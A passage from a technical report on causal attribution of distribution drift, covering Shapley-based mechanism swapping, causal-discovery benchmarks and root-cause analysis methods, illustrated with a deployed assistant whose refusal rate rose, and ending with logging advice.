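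| Rules swapped | Mean of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| A's only | 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 |
| Y's only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| A's and Y's | 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68 |

If the analyst swaps A's rule first, it adds 0.70, and Y's rule then adds 0.63. In the other order, Y's rule adds 0.21 and A's adds 1.12. Budhathoki and colleagues average each rule's contribution over all orders, which gives A's rule 0.91 and Y's 0.42. B's rule gets nothing because it is the same in both periods.

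These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The general formula is:

```
share of j  =  sum, over every set T that leaves out j, of

      |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!   ×   ( ψ(T with j) − ψ(T) )
```

Here n is the number of mechanisms, |T| is the number of mechanisms in the set T, and ψ(T) is a summary of the output, such as its mean, after the analyst swaps the mechanisms in T. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of T come before j. The shares always add up to the whole change. A share can be negative if a mechanism's change pushed the output in the opposite direction.

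In the refusal example, this gives language mix and model version a quarter point each from the half point that arose only because both changed. The shares of the three-point rise are therefore 1.25 points for language mix, 1.25 for model version and 0.5 for index age.

The number of hybrids doubles with each added mechanism. Seven series need 128 hybrids and thirty need more than a billion, so larger systems require an approximation. Zhou and colleagues report that a system of 34 variables with a year of daily data takes minutes.

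They also list temporal dependence as something these attribution methods still need to include. A time series graph has a separate node for A on every day, but it makes sense to treat A's rule as one mechanism and swap it on all days at once. The system then takes time to settle. If A's constant changed at the start of a 30-day month, A would average about 2.7 over that month instead of 3, so comparing monthly averages would understate the eventual drift.

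### The direct cause and the origin

B is the only direct cause of Y, but its share is zero because its mechanism did not change. B rose because A rose, so the attribution identifies A's mechanism as the main origin of the drift. An operator who looked only at the arrows into Y would investigate B and find its mechanism unchanged.

Shares describe where a change began, which may not be the best place to stop it. B has a share of zero, but if the operator could hold B at its old mean of 0.7, Y would fall from 1.68 to 0.56, undoing 1.12 of the 1.33 rise.

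Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the income difference between men and women in 30,718 US census records from 1994, comparing the sexes instead of two time periods. They used the PC algorithm to find which of education, occupation and income were linked, then chose the directions themselves, with education affecting occupation and both affecting income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education tended to have different jobs. The shares for education and for the mechanism for income were close to zero.

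*Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) also applies this attribution to a graph learned from data. Errors in a learned graph carry over to the shares computed from it.

### How a wrong arrow moves the blame

Suppose A affects B within the same time step, and A no longer carries over from one step to the next. The means are as before, so the correct shares are too. But PCMCI+ can now find only an undirected link between A and B, however much data it has, and the analyst has to choose a direction. If the analyst chooses B → A, the graph becomes:

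```
A ← B → Y
```

A now has no path to Y, so its share is zero. B has no parents, so the rise in its mean from 0.7 to 2.1 looks like a change in B's own mechanism, and the whole 0.91 moves from A to B. If A is the rebuild schedule and B is the age of the index, the operator will ask the wrong team for an explanation.

Other errors have different effects:

| Error in the graph | A's share | B's share | Y's share |
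|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0 | 0.42 |
| A → B reversed | 0 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| A → B missing | 0 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| B → Y missing | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| False arrow A → Y added | 0.91 | 0 | 0.42 |

The last row assumes enough data to estimate the false arrow's effect as zero. The method in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) uses this tolerance for extra arrows. It needs only a causal ordering of the variables, in which causes come before their effects, not the full graph.

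A missing arrow can distort attribution more than a false one that respects the ordering. PCMCI is prone to this error because it misses weak links when logs are short. An operator reading the graph can treat a missing arrow as "not yet detected", but the attribution method sets its effect to exactly zero, so that input's contribution to the drift is assigned to the output's own mechanism.

The drift can sometimes reveal a reversed arrow. With the correct graph, only the rules for A and Y changed. With the reversed graph, three rules must have changed, including the one that generates A from B, because its constant rises from 0.67 to 2.01. An analyst who expects few mechanisms to change at once should therefore prefer the correct graph. If B's rule had also changed, both graphs would require three changes, and the number of changes would no longer distinguish them.

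Zhou and colleagues simulated these errors in an invented online shop with prices, page views, a conversion rate and revenue. In one test, they reversed the arrows among the first three and changed only the mechanism for price. The graph-based attribution assigned the change to the wrong variables, and produced more false causes than a simple arithmetic breakdown without a causal graph. No independence test could have detected the error, because every pair of variables was linked.

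In another test, they left out the arrows among those three variables. When the mechanisms for price and page views changed, the attribution was wrong again, and a standard software check failed to reject the oversimplified graph. The attribution was right when only the conversion rate's mechanism changed, because nothing upstream of it had changed.

### Why a model became less accurate

An operator who has labels (the correct answers) can ask why a model's performance fell instead of why its outputs changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) swap mechanisms in the same way in *Why did the Model Fail?*, but set ψ to the model's average error.

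Their analysis of a simple case shows that attributing a drift requires the causal graph as well as the data. Suppose a model predicts Y as 0.9 times X. In one system, X causes Y and the mean of X rises from 1 to 3. In another, Y causes X and the mean of Y rises from 1 to 3. The model's squared error rises by 0.08 in both, but the rise is due to a change in the mechanism for X in the first system and in the mechanism for Y in the second.

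A change that does no harm by itself can still get a share of the drift. Suppose a model predicts that Y equals X, which is correct on average at first. Then each unit of X starts to add 1.2 to Y, and the mean of X rises from 1 to 3 while its variance stays at 1. The squared error rises by 0.40. The shift in X alone would not have raised the error, since the model was right for both large and small X, but it enlarges the error caused by the new relationship between X and Y. The shift in X gets a share of 0.16, and the change in the relationship gets 0.24.

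Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of that difference, or 29.5 percent, to the age distribution.

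They then added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, which reduced the performance gap by 36.6 percent. The two percentages needn't match, because retraining changes the model as well as the data. The result is still useful evidence, because few attribution studies act on a share and measure the effect. But the researchers had introduced the age shift themselves, so this was an easier case than a real investigation.

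On tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to differences in the images and little to differences in how the labels depend on them. The true shares for this data are unknown, so the researchers also generated artificial faces and altered between one and six of the mechanisms behind attributes such as baldness and glasses. The altered mechanisms received the largest shares about 90 percent of the time. The researchers gave the method the correct graph and kept only cases in which accuracy changed by at least one percentage point.

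### What would reverse the drift?

Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, look for the variables one would have to control to restore the earlier distribution. Like CD-NOD, their method adds time to the graph as a variable. It then runs the PC algorithm and selects the variables with an arrow from time.

In the A, B, Y system, those are A and Y. Restoring their old rules is enough to reverse the drift, as long as Y can still respond to B. If the operator can only force variables to follow a fixed distribution, regardless of their causes, the operator also has to control the ancestors, which adds B.

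Komnick and colleagues explain the difference with a garden sprinkler that switches off in the evening and whenever it rains. Turning it on every evening would make the street wet again, but the sprinkler would also run in the rain, which it never did before. To recreate the afternoon properly, someone must either turn the sprinkler on only when there is no rain or control the weather as well.

The method located the changed variables even when most of the graph was wrong. The researchers simulated streams of student records with 31 variables. In 5,000 records without drift, the PC algorithm recovered 8 of 26 true arrows and reversed another 16. When a support programme for girls began partway through the stream, the method still identified school support as the drifting variable in all ten runs. In streams of census records, where the algorithm recovered half the arrows, the method found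 a changed rule for occupation in nine of ten runs.

Finding what changed is probably easier than calculating its share of a drift further downstream, because it depends mainly on tests around the changed variable. Calculating the share requires correctly directed arrows along the whole route to the output. With 16 of 26 arrows reversed, an analyst could still have learned that school support changed, but should not have trusted any estimate of how much this affected grades. These streams also had thousands of records and abrupt changes, so they are weak evidence about a 61-day log.

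### Crediting inputs without a graph

Some Shapley methods need no causal graph, because they explain a fixed model whose inputs are already known. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) describes a method that replaces the values of one input at a time with values from the other period, runs the model, and averages over the orders of replacement. In the paper's main example, a model predicts salaries from location, education and experience. On the second of three days, a data bug writes "springfield" instead of "Springfield", so the model places everyone in the other town. The method correctly attributed most of that day's drift to location.

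*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the shift to changes in the make-up of the data. For a loan model, these might be changes in the share of applicants who have jobs and in the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. A decision tree defines the subgroups. For models that are not single trees, the method also reports how much of the shift the chosen tree leaves unexplained.

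In one example, a random forest's average predicted rate of malignant tumours fell by 25.3 percentage points between two sets of patients. The method takes its subgroups from whichever of the forest's 100 trees leaves the least of the fall unexplained. Across the trees, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 percent. A small unexplained share means that the subgroups account for the shift arithmetically, but it isn't evidence that the shift began with them.

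The A, B, Y system shows how the answers differ. Y's old rule, 0.5 × B, can be treated as a model that receives both A and B. A method that attributes drift to inputs gives B all 0.70 and A nothing, because the model does not use A. With the new rule as the model, it gives B 1.12. The change of rule gets no share in either case, because the method holds the model fixed.

| Method | What gets the credit | Question it answers |
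|---|---|---|
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Mechanisms in a causal graph | Where did the change in the output begin, and how much came from each origin? |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanisms in a causal graph | Where did the loss of accuracy begin? |
| Komnick and colleagues | Variables with an arrow from time | Which rules would have to change back? |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | Inputs to a fixed model | Through which inputs did the shift reach the model? |
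| Bewley and colleagues | Proportions of subgroups | Which changes in the make-up of the data moved the average prediction? |

Knowing which input caused the drift may not be enough to choose a repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, in a case where their recorded activity falls. Customers might be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a failed database join might have filled their activity with zeros, which doesn't make them more likely to cancel.

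They tested what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong source of drift, by estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, without new labels. A method that assumes the customers' behaviour changed was off by 0.01 when it had, but by 0.16 when a join had failed. That was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed at all. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 after the customers' behaviour changed.

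A causal graph helps here only if the two sources can be distinguished in the log. If recorded activity is the only variable, a change in either one counts as a change in the same mechanism.

### The choice of measure

Shares depend heavily on which feature of the output the analyst wants to explain. In the original A, B, Y system, with its lags and carry-over, three reasonable measures give three different pictures:

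| What is being explained | A's share | B's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean of Y | 68% | 0 | 32% |
| Change in the variance of Y | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Divergence of the whole system | 21% | 0 | 79% |

A's new constant shifts every value of A by the same amount, so it does not affect the variance of Y. The stronger effect of B on Y raises that variance from 1.59 to 2.51. The last row uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the old system predicts new data. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that this divergence splits into one term per mechanism, so it needs no averaging over orders. However, it covers changes in all the variables, including those that never reach the output.

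Two measures of the same shift can give the inputs different shares. Shanbhag and colleagues consider a model that outputs x − y, with x going from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2. The output falls by 1, and explaining this signed change gives x a share of +1 and y a share of −2. If the analyst instead explains the size of the change, ignoring its sign, x gets 0 and y gets 1. An operator should therefore choose the measure before seeing any shares. An operator worried about the average refusal rate should explain the mean, but might prefer the variance if the concern is sudden bad days.

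### The choice of order

Zhou and colleagues object to averaging over all orders. They argue that some orders are causally impossible when one cause affects another, and that the analyst should swap the upstream mechanism first. In the A, B, Y system, this would give A 0.70 and Y 0.63, instead of 0.91 and 0.42. In their simulations, these ordered shares were closer to the true shares than Shapley values were whenever two mechanisms changed.

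The simulations cannot show that this ordering is correct, because Zhou and colleagues also use it to define the true share. The orders they reject also seem possible. Y's rule could have changed while A stayed at its old level, just as a team can release a new model version before its traffic changes. A causal graph orders the variables, but it does not determine which rule changes first. Swapping upstream rules first is a reasonable convention and needs fewer hybrids. An analyst can report both versions, since the gap between them indicates how much of the drift came from changes acting together.

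Real models can show large effects of this kind. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how versions of the same language model rate research papers under different instructions. With an explicit target acceptance rate in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 79 percentage points fewer papers than Opus 4.6. When a one-line system prompt replaced the usual one, the gap was 43 points. The sample was only 24 papers, but the newer version was much stricter under every prompt. The size of the version's effect depended on which prompt the researchers held fixed.

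### Estimating each mechanism twice

The shares for A, B and Y so far were calculated from the true rules. In practice, the analyst estimates each rule separately for each period, and the two estimates differ slightly even if the rule never changed. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that an unchanged rule will therefore usually get a nonzero share.

With 30 days in each month, this error can be large. In the refusal example without index age, if the assistant's rule is the same in March and April, the standard error of the rule's share is about 0.35 percentage points under the daily variation and noise assumed earlier. The analysis could easily attribute half a percentage point of drift to a change in the rule when there was none.

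To reduce such errors, Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing each variable for a changed mechanism, as CD-NOD does. If the test finds no change in a variable's mechanism, the analyst fits a single rule to both periods and sets that variable's share to zero. This works well with plenty of data, but with a short log the test may miss a real change. That variable's share of the drift then goes to other mechanisms or remains unexplained.

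Their simulations used systems of two to five variables with a known graph, and each changed mechanism shifted by between 1 and 5. With 500 observations in each period, linear regression gave shares whose errors added up to 0.29 on average. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, did worse because the true rules were linear and the trees had to learn that from the data. Given the correct graph, Zhou and colleagues found the right causes with 100 observations but not with 30.

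### When the two periods barely overlap

Every hybrid combines a rule from one period with inputs from the other. To find how March's assistant would have handled April's traffic, the analyst needs March data that resemble April's. In the refusal example, hardly any March days have a non-English share as large as a typical April day's, so a regression on daily averages has to extrapolate.

Individual prompts overlap much better. Suppose March's assistant refuses 2.5 percent of English prompts and 12.5 percent of the others, which gives the overall rate of 4.5 percent. The analyst can reweight March's prompts to match April's languages by counting each non-English prompt 1.5 times and each English one 0.875 times:

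```
0.8 × 0.875 × 2.5  +  0.2 × 1.5 × 12.5  =  5.5 percent
```

The shift in language therefore adds one point under the old version, and the analyst has not had to extrapolate from daily averages.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine reweighting with regression, so that an error in one can be corrected by the other. For a single input x and an output y, their estimate is:

```
average of g(x) over April  +  average of w(x) × (y − g(x)) over March
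```

Here g(x) is the output that a regression on March data predicts, and w(x) is the weight. Suppose the regression is poor and predicts 4.5 percent for every prompt. The first term is then 4.5 and the second is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8 = 1, so the total is still 5.5. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the second term averages to zero and the total is still right. With several mechanisms, the same protection applies to each one separately.

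Neither the reweighting nor the regression can make up for missing overlap. If some of April's new customers write in a language that nobody used in March, there are no March prompts in that language to reweight, and the regression can only extrapolate from other languages. The calculation also assumes that April's non-English prompts resemble March's in everything else that affects refusals. If the new customers ask about different products, language alone is too coarse an input, and the calculation will wrongly attribute the effect of their different questions to the assistant's rule.

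## How often are these methods right where the true causes are known?

To score a method, researchers need a system whose true causes they know. They can simulate one, use a natural one such as a river network, or break part of a working system on purpose. PCMCI did well in the simulations in the paper that introduced it, but much less well in most tests that other researchers designed. The tests most similar to drift attribution use faults in software services. In those tests, simply comparing each measurement before and after the fault has worked far better than a method built on PCMCI.

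### The 2019 simulations

Runge and colleagues simulated networks of 2 to 100 series, each 150 time steps long. For each network size they drew 20 random networks, usually with as many links between series as there were series. Every link in these linear networks had the same strength, but some series depended much more on their own past than others did. They generated 100 datasets from each network and searched for links at lags of up to five steps, using a 5 percent significance level.

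| Method | True links | False links |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Finds some less than 20 percent of the time | Very many |
| Full conditioning, as in a Granger test | Finds about 80 percent with 5 series and 40 percent with 20; cannot run with more than 30 | About 5 percent |
| PC algorithm | Finds fewer than Lasso on average | Mostly below 5 percent, but up to 25 percent for some strongly autocorrelated pairs |
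| Lasso | Finds more than full conditioning on average, but keeps missing certain links | Below 5 percent |
| PCMCI | Finds as many as Lasso or more, even with 100 series | About 5 percent |

With up to 20 series, PCMCI found links between strongly autocorrelated series almost as often as links between weakly autocorrelated ones. Even with five series, full conditioning found some of the links between strongly autocorrelated series only 60 percent of the time.

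Lasso and PC both produced fewer false links than the 5 percent significance level allows, so part of PCMCI's lead over them may come from a looser threshold. Runge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection rates hard to compare, because neither Lasso nor PC is easy to calibrate to a chosen level.

Choosing the conditioning variables carefully also helped to limit false links with nonlinear tests. With GPDC and 250 time steps, full conditioning produced too many false links once there were ten or more series. PCMCI's false-positive rate stayed close to 5 percent, though it was slightly higher in larger networks. With CMI and 500 time steps, full conditioning found almost no links.

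### Why a 5 percent error rate can mean mostly false arrows

The false-positive rate is the share of absent links that a method reports by mistake. An operator looking at a finished graph needs a different number, the share of its arrows that are real:

```
false-positive rate  =  false links reported / all absent links
precision            =  true links reported  / all links reported
recall               =  true links reported  / all true links
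```

The two can differ greatly because most possible links are absent. Ten series with five lags have 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 possible lagged links between different series. If 10 are real, a 5 percent error rate on the other 440 produces 22 false arrows. For the network sizes in the simulations, the best possible results are:

| Series | Possible links | True links | Expected false arrows | Precision if the method finds every true link |
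|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 450 | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 20 | 94 | 18% |
| 100 | 49,500 | 100 | 2,470 | 4% |

So PCMCI can control false positives as designed and still return a graph in which most arrows are wrong. Controlling the false discovery rate would remove most of the false arrows, but also some real ones. The same arithmetic helps explain why other researchers, including Sadeghi and colleagues in their comparison with CD-NOTS, have reported low precision for PCMCI.

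### Measurement noise and trends

Runge and colleagues also added measurement noise, which affects the recorded values but not the system. It did little harm when its standard deviation was at most a quarter of the standard deviation of the system's own noise. When the two were about equal, all the methods did worse, and only full conditioning still controlled false links. The other methods could no longer reliably recognise common causes.

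A refusal rate can easily be this noisy if the team grades only a sample of answers. With a true rate of 5 percent, grading 1,000 answers a day gives a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, more than the half-point of daily noise assumed in the earlier calculations. Grading 100,000 answers a day would reduce the error to about 0.07 points.

PCMCI performed well despite the sinusoidal trend in the 2019 simulations, but other trends can be much harder to handle. *CausalCompass* added a seasonal cycle and a straight-line trend to every series, with a different slope for each. Over 1,000 steps, the trend raised the first series by 5 units and the tenth by 50. With these additions, all 11 methods, including PCMCI, did markedly worse on linear systems.

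These trends made every series rise for the whole record, whereas a sinusoid keeps returning to its starting level. The researchers also added the trends after simulating the system, so no causal link carried them from one series to another. An operator's log could look similar if traffic, index age and refusals all rose for unrelated reasons.

### What happens when other researchers break the assumptions

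Stein and colleagues built *TCD-Arena* to test methods as violations of the usual assumptions get gradually worse. For each of the 33 violations, they generated 8,000 datasets at five levels of severity, with five or seven series and 250 or 1,000 time steps. They counted each method's missing and false links and divided the total by the number of true links, so perfect recovery scores 0 and reporting no links scores 1.

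| Method | Average error on lagged links |
|---|---|
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.41 |
| Linear Granger-type regression | 0.42 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.54 |
| Plain lagged correlation | 0.58 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 |

PCMCI did slightly worse than correlation, which does not separate direct links from indirect ones. One reason may be that half of the simulated settings included effects within a single time step. PCMCI+, which allows for these effects, had a lower error. The systems were also small and the records fairly long, so conditioning on everything had little downside. PCMCI's main advantage over Granger-type methods appears when there are many series and few time steps.

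The averages include violations so severe that correlation did no better than chance, so they do not predict the error on an ordinary log. They also overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold for reporting a link using the true graph, which an operator does not have.

Choosing the wrong maximum lag also increased the errors. PCMCI's error rose from 0.60 to 0.87 when the maximum was shorter than the longest true lag, and to 0.68 when it was about two steps too long. This supports Runge and colleagues' advice to err on the long side, but the extra lags added error as well as computing time, and they raised PCMCI's error more than any other method's.

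The ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark. VAR-LiNGAM was the best single method for lagged links in *TCD-Arena* but came last of 11 in *CausalCompass*. *CausalCompass* measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true link higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over all scenarios with ten series, VAR-LiNGAM scored 0.59, PCMCI scored 0.75, and the best method, a neural network called CUTS+, scored 0.84.

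The data may explain part of the reversal. Most of the *TCD-Arena* simulations were linear, while *CausalCompass* also used a chaotic nonlinear system, which a linear method like VAR-LiNGAM cannot represent. Two of the four neural networks in *CausalCompass* scored about the same as PCMCI, so neural networks were not uniformly better.

Stein and colleagues also averaged the methods' outputs, which gave an error of 0.39 on lagged links, slightly below that of the best single method. A weighted combination had an error of 0.36, but learning the weights required simulated systems with known graphs, and those weights might not suit a real log.

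### Rivers with a known direction of flow

Rivers provide real data with a known causal graph, because water flows from upstream stations to downstream ones. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of flow measurements, recorded every 15 minutes at 666 stations in eastern Germany. They ran each method on thousands of small groups of stations. The data violate several assumptions. Rain is an unrecorded common cause, and the lag between two stations changes because water travels faster when the river is high.

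The researchers compared causal discovery methods with very simple rules. One rule draws an arrow from the river with the smaller average flow to the one with the larger, since rivers usually grow as they go downstream. A stricter version links each station only to the next larger one. These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Group of stations | PCMCI | Linear Granger | Smaller to larger | Smaller to next larger |
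|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five connected stations | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Five stations in a single chain | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Two connected stations and one unrelated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Two separate groups of five | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

PCMCI did best when some of the stations were unrelated to one another. It did worse on groups where every station belonged to the same river system and probably shared the same weather. An operator's inputs are likely to resemble these connected groups.

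The Granger test did better here than in the 2019 simulations, probably because there were only a few series and the record was very long. The simple rules did well because they use knowledge about rivers that the causal methods don't use. An operator has similar knowledge about a pipeline, such as which component feeds which.

More data did not always help. On sets of five stations drawn from a group of 42 near the Elbe, PCMCI scored 0.60 with all five years of data, 0.69 with a single month of almost no rain, and 0.60 with a month that included a major flood. A quiet period may contain fewer shocks that affect several stations at once, which would make the influence of one station on the next easier to see. But some methods did better during the flood, and the researchers found no rule for choosing a period that suited every method.

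They reported each method's results using the settings that scored best against the true graph. They warn that this may overestimate how well a method would do in practice.

### Finding an injected fault

A microservice system is an application made of many small programs, called services, that call one another. Engineers record metrics for each service, such as processor use, memory and response time. When one service develops a fault, the metrics of others often change too. Root cause analysis aims to identify the service where the fault began. This task is much closer to drift attribution than recovering a whole causal graph is, because both involve tracing an observed change to its source.

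Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, evaluated 21 methods on 425 fault cases from three demonstration systems. Online Boutique and Sock Shop are small online shops, and Train Ticket is a booking system with 64 services. The researchers created some of the cases themselves by overloading a processor, leaking memory, straining a disk, delaying network traffic or dropping some of it.

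Each method ranks the services from most to least suspicious. The researchers used two measures of top-k accuracy:

```
AC@k   =  share of cases with the true source among the top k suspects
Avg@5  =  (AC@1 + AC@2 + AC@3 + AC@4 + AC@5) / 5
```

If a method always ranked the true source second, AC@1 would be 0, AC@2 through AC@5 would each be 1, and Avg@5, the mean of all five, would be 0.8. Random guessing among 12 services gives an Avg@5 of 0.25.

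MicroCause is the PCMCI-based method in the comparison. It builds a graph with PCMCI, then follows the arrows in a random walk to rank the suspects. The table gives Avg@5 averaged over the five types of fault, with the exact time of the fault known to the methods that need it. The Sock Shop column covers the 125 cases that Pham and colleagues collected:

| Method | Source of the graph | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket |
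|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| MicroCause | PCMCI | 0.43 | 0.38 | Over 2 hours per case |
| PC with PageRank | PC | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| CIRCA | PC | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| NSigma | None | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| BARO | None | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

MicroCause beat random choice on Online Boutique but hardly at all on Sock Shop. On Train Ticket, with its 212 metrics, it exceeded the time limit. NSigma and BARO did far better without any causal graph. NSigma measures how far each metric moved after the fault, in units of its usual variation:

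```
NSigma:  (value after − mean before)   / standard deviation before
BARO:    (value after − median before) / interquartile range before
```

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. BARO's version is safer when the fault time is uncertain. When Pham and colleagues gave the methods a fault time 60 seconds too late, NSigma's average on Train Ticket fell from 0.79 to 0.05, while BARO's barely changed.

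To see why, suppose two metrics normally vary with a standard deviation of 1. When a fault starts, one jumps by 50 and the other by 5. The analyst has ten minutes of normal data but also counts the first minute of the fault as normal. That minute inflates the standard deviation, most of all for the metric that jumped more, so NSigma gives the two metrics nearly equal scores, 3.2 and 2.6. BARO uses the median and interquartile range, which hardly change, so its scores are about 33 and 3.

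An operator could make a similar error by dating the start of a drift from the first alert. If the drift began two weeks earlier, the "before" period contains part of it.

### Why a good graph may not name the right input

Pham and colleagues also scored the causal graphs, using simulated systems with 10 or 50 variables. PCMCI's F-scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. On one set of systems with 50 variables and 100 true links, its graphs averaged 986 errors. Most must have been false links, since only 100 true ones could be missed or reversed. One likely reason is the large number of possible links, as in the earlier calculation. Same-step effects, if the simulated systems had any, would be another.

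PC and FCI, a relative of PC that allows for unrecorded common causes, produced the best graphs, with F-scores from 0.24 to 0.50. But combining either method's graphs with PageRank or a random walk mostly gave results close to random choice on the real systems. The F-scores come from different datasets, so they don't show how accurate the graphs of the real systems were. Still, choosing the discovery method with the best graph scores was not enough to get good results on those systems.

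The ranking step made a large difference. CIRCA also started from a PC graph in this study, but it identified the source far more often than PC with PageRank. PageRank ranks metrics by their position in the graph. CIRCA learns how each metric depended on its parents before the failure, then tests which metrics no longer follow that pattern, to find which mechanism changed. But NSigma did about as well or better without a graph, so most of CIRCA's success may have come from comparing the two periods. CIRCA was designed to use the known pattern of calls between services, which was unavailable here, so the study did not test it under the best conditions.

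A score for the whole graph also gives every link equal weight, while an operator cares about the links that lead to one output. Suppose the true graph has 12 links and index age caused the drift in refusals:

| | True links found | False links | F-score | Route from index age to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 11 of 12 | 0 | 0.96 | Missing |
| Method 2 | 3 of 12 | 0 | 0.40 | Found |

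The first method cannot trace this drift to index age, even though its graph is nearly perfect. The second can, because its graph includes the links needed to do so, although it misses most of the system. Komnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated student records, where their method kept identifying the drifting variable although most of the arrows in its graph were wrong.

### More faults and more kinds of data

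The largest collection of such cases is *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 735 failures from the same three systems, including 375 from the earlier study, and covers 11 types of fault. The researchers created 90 of the cases by changing a service's code, for example by passing a wrong parameter or leaving out a function call.

These code faults are the nearest equivalent to an unlogged model release. The evidence for them is often outside the metrics. *RCAEval* identifies the source from error messages that point to the faulty line, or from response codes if there is no such message. A language model whose new version refuses more prompts may produce no error message.

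The collection also includes request traces, which record the path of each request through the services. On 90 Train Ticket failures caused by resource and network faults, TraceRCA, which uses these traces, had an average Avg@5 of 0.77, compared with 0.46 for CIRCA, which uses metrics. MicroRank also uses traces but reached only 0.31, so using traces did not guarantee a high score.

Adding data to an existing method also had mixed results. When Pham and colleagues gave CIRCA logs and traces as well as metrics, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.13. The same change raised the score of RCD, which searches for the source in small groups of metrics, from 0.13 to 0.54. An operator who adds logs to an analysis should therefore check whether they improve it.

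### How close are these tests to a deployed model?

The series to explain in these tests were simulated values, river flows and service metrics, not the outputs of a deployed machine-learning or language model. The results are therefore indirect evidence of how likely an operator is to explain a refusal rate.

The injected faults are easier to trace than the April drift. Each one starts abruptly in a single service, which usually has a metric that responds directly, such as processor use during a processor overload. The source is then often the metric that changes most, which suits BARO and NSigma. In the refusal example, language mix, prompt length, index age and model version all changed. Ranking them by how much they changed could put prompt length near the top, although it has no effect on refusals.

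Pham and colleagues also used a generator that simulates faults by changing the probabilities that link a variable to its causes, which need not make any metric surge. With ten variables, BARO's ranking had an Avg@5 of 0.22 on these faults, below the 0.30 of random choice. RCD, whose developers designed that generator, scored 0.89. On another generator, which disturbs a variable's noise directly, BARO scored 0.92 and RCD 0.28.

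A model release that makes the assistant more sensitive to certain prompts may resemble the first generator, and a broken data feed may resemble the second. A method that is good at finding one kind of change may not find the other. Planting a known change of each kind in the operator's own system would be a more relevant test than any of these benchmarks.

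## How should an attribution be carried out and checked on a deployed model?

The team that runs the assistant can explain much of April's rise in refusals without causal discovery, by tracing in its own code how prompts lead to refusals and by rerunning the model. It needs PCMCI+ and similar methods only to look for the causes of the prompts. The team therefore starts by mapping the system and checking the logs, then reruns the model, and uses causal discovery last.

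### Drawing the known part of the graph

The system maps that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 contain three kinds of variable. Data variables are the values that each step of the software passes on, such as the prompt, the retrieved passages and the reply. Modulators are settings and conditions that affect how a step works, such as the model version or the age of the index. Random variables are facts about the outside world, such as which languages customers speak, and the team sees them only through the data. A small map of the assistant might look like this:

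```
outside world   advertising abroad, partner site  →  customers  →  prompts
retrieval       prompts, index age                →  passages
reply           prompts, passages, model version, prompt template  →  refusal
```

The arrows in the last two rows come from the code, which also rules out others, such as an arrow from a prompt to the date of the last index rebuild.

Leest and colleagues search the map in stages. A coarse view, with one variable per subsystem, shows which team's output shifted first. A detailed view of that team's subsystem then shows which step is responsible. The search ends if a modulator explains the shift. In the refusal example, that modulator is index age, which points to the rebuild schedule.

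If the shift traces back to the raw data entering the pipeline, the search turns to causes outside the pipeline, as it would for a change in language mix. If no known outside cause explains the shift either, the method cannot determine the source, which could still be an internal fault or an unrecorded event.

Each stage uses an existing attribution method, such as the mechanism swapping of Budhathoki and colleagues. The maps also need records linking each decision to the data behind it, but current tools often trace only tables or columns. Leest and colleagues proposed the maps but left controlled experiments and case studies to later work.

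### What to log

The team can rerun or compare only what it has kept. For each request, it should record at least the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The prompt, or a random sample of prompts if privacy rules require it | Rerunning old inputs |
| Model version and prompt template | Grouping replies by the rule that produced them, even during a gradual rollout |
| Identifier and build time of the index, with a saved copy | Calculating its age, and rerunning a prompt with the same passages |
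| Detected language, and the version of the language detector | Telling a new mix of customers from a new way of labelling them |
| Whether each lookup succeeded | Finding failures that default values would hide |
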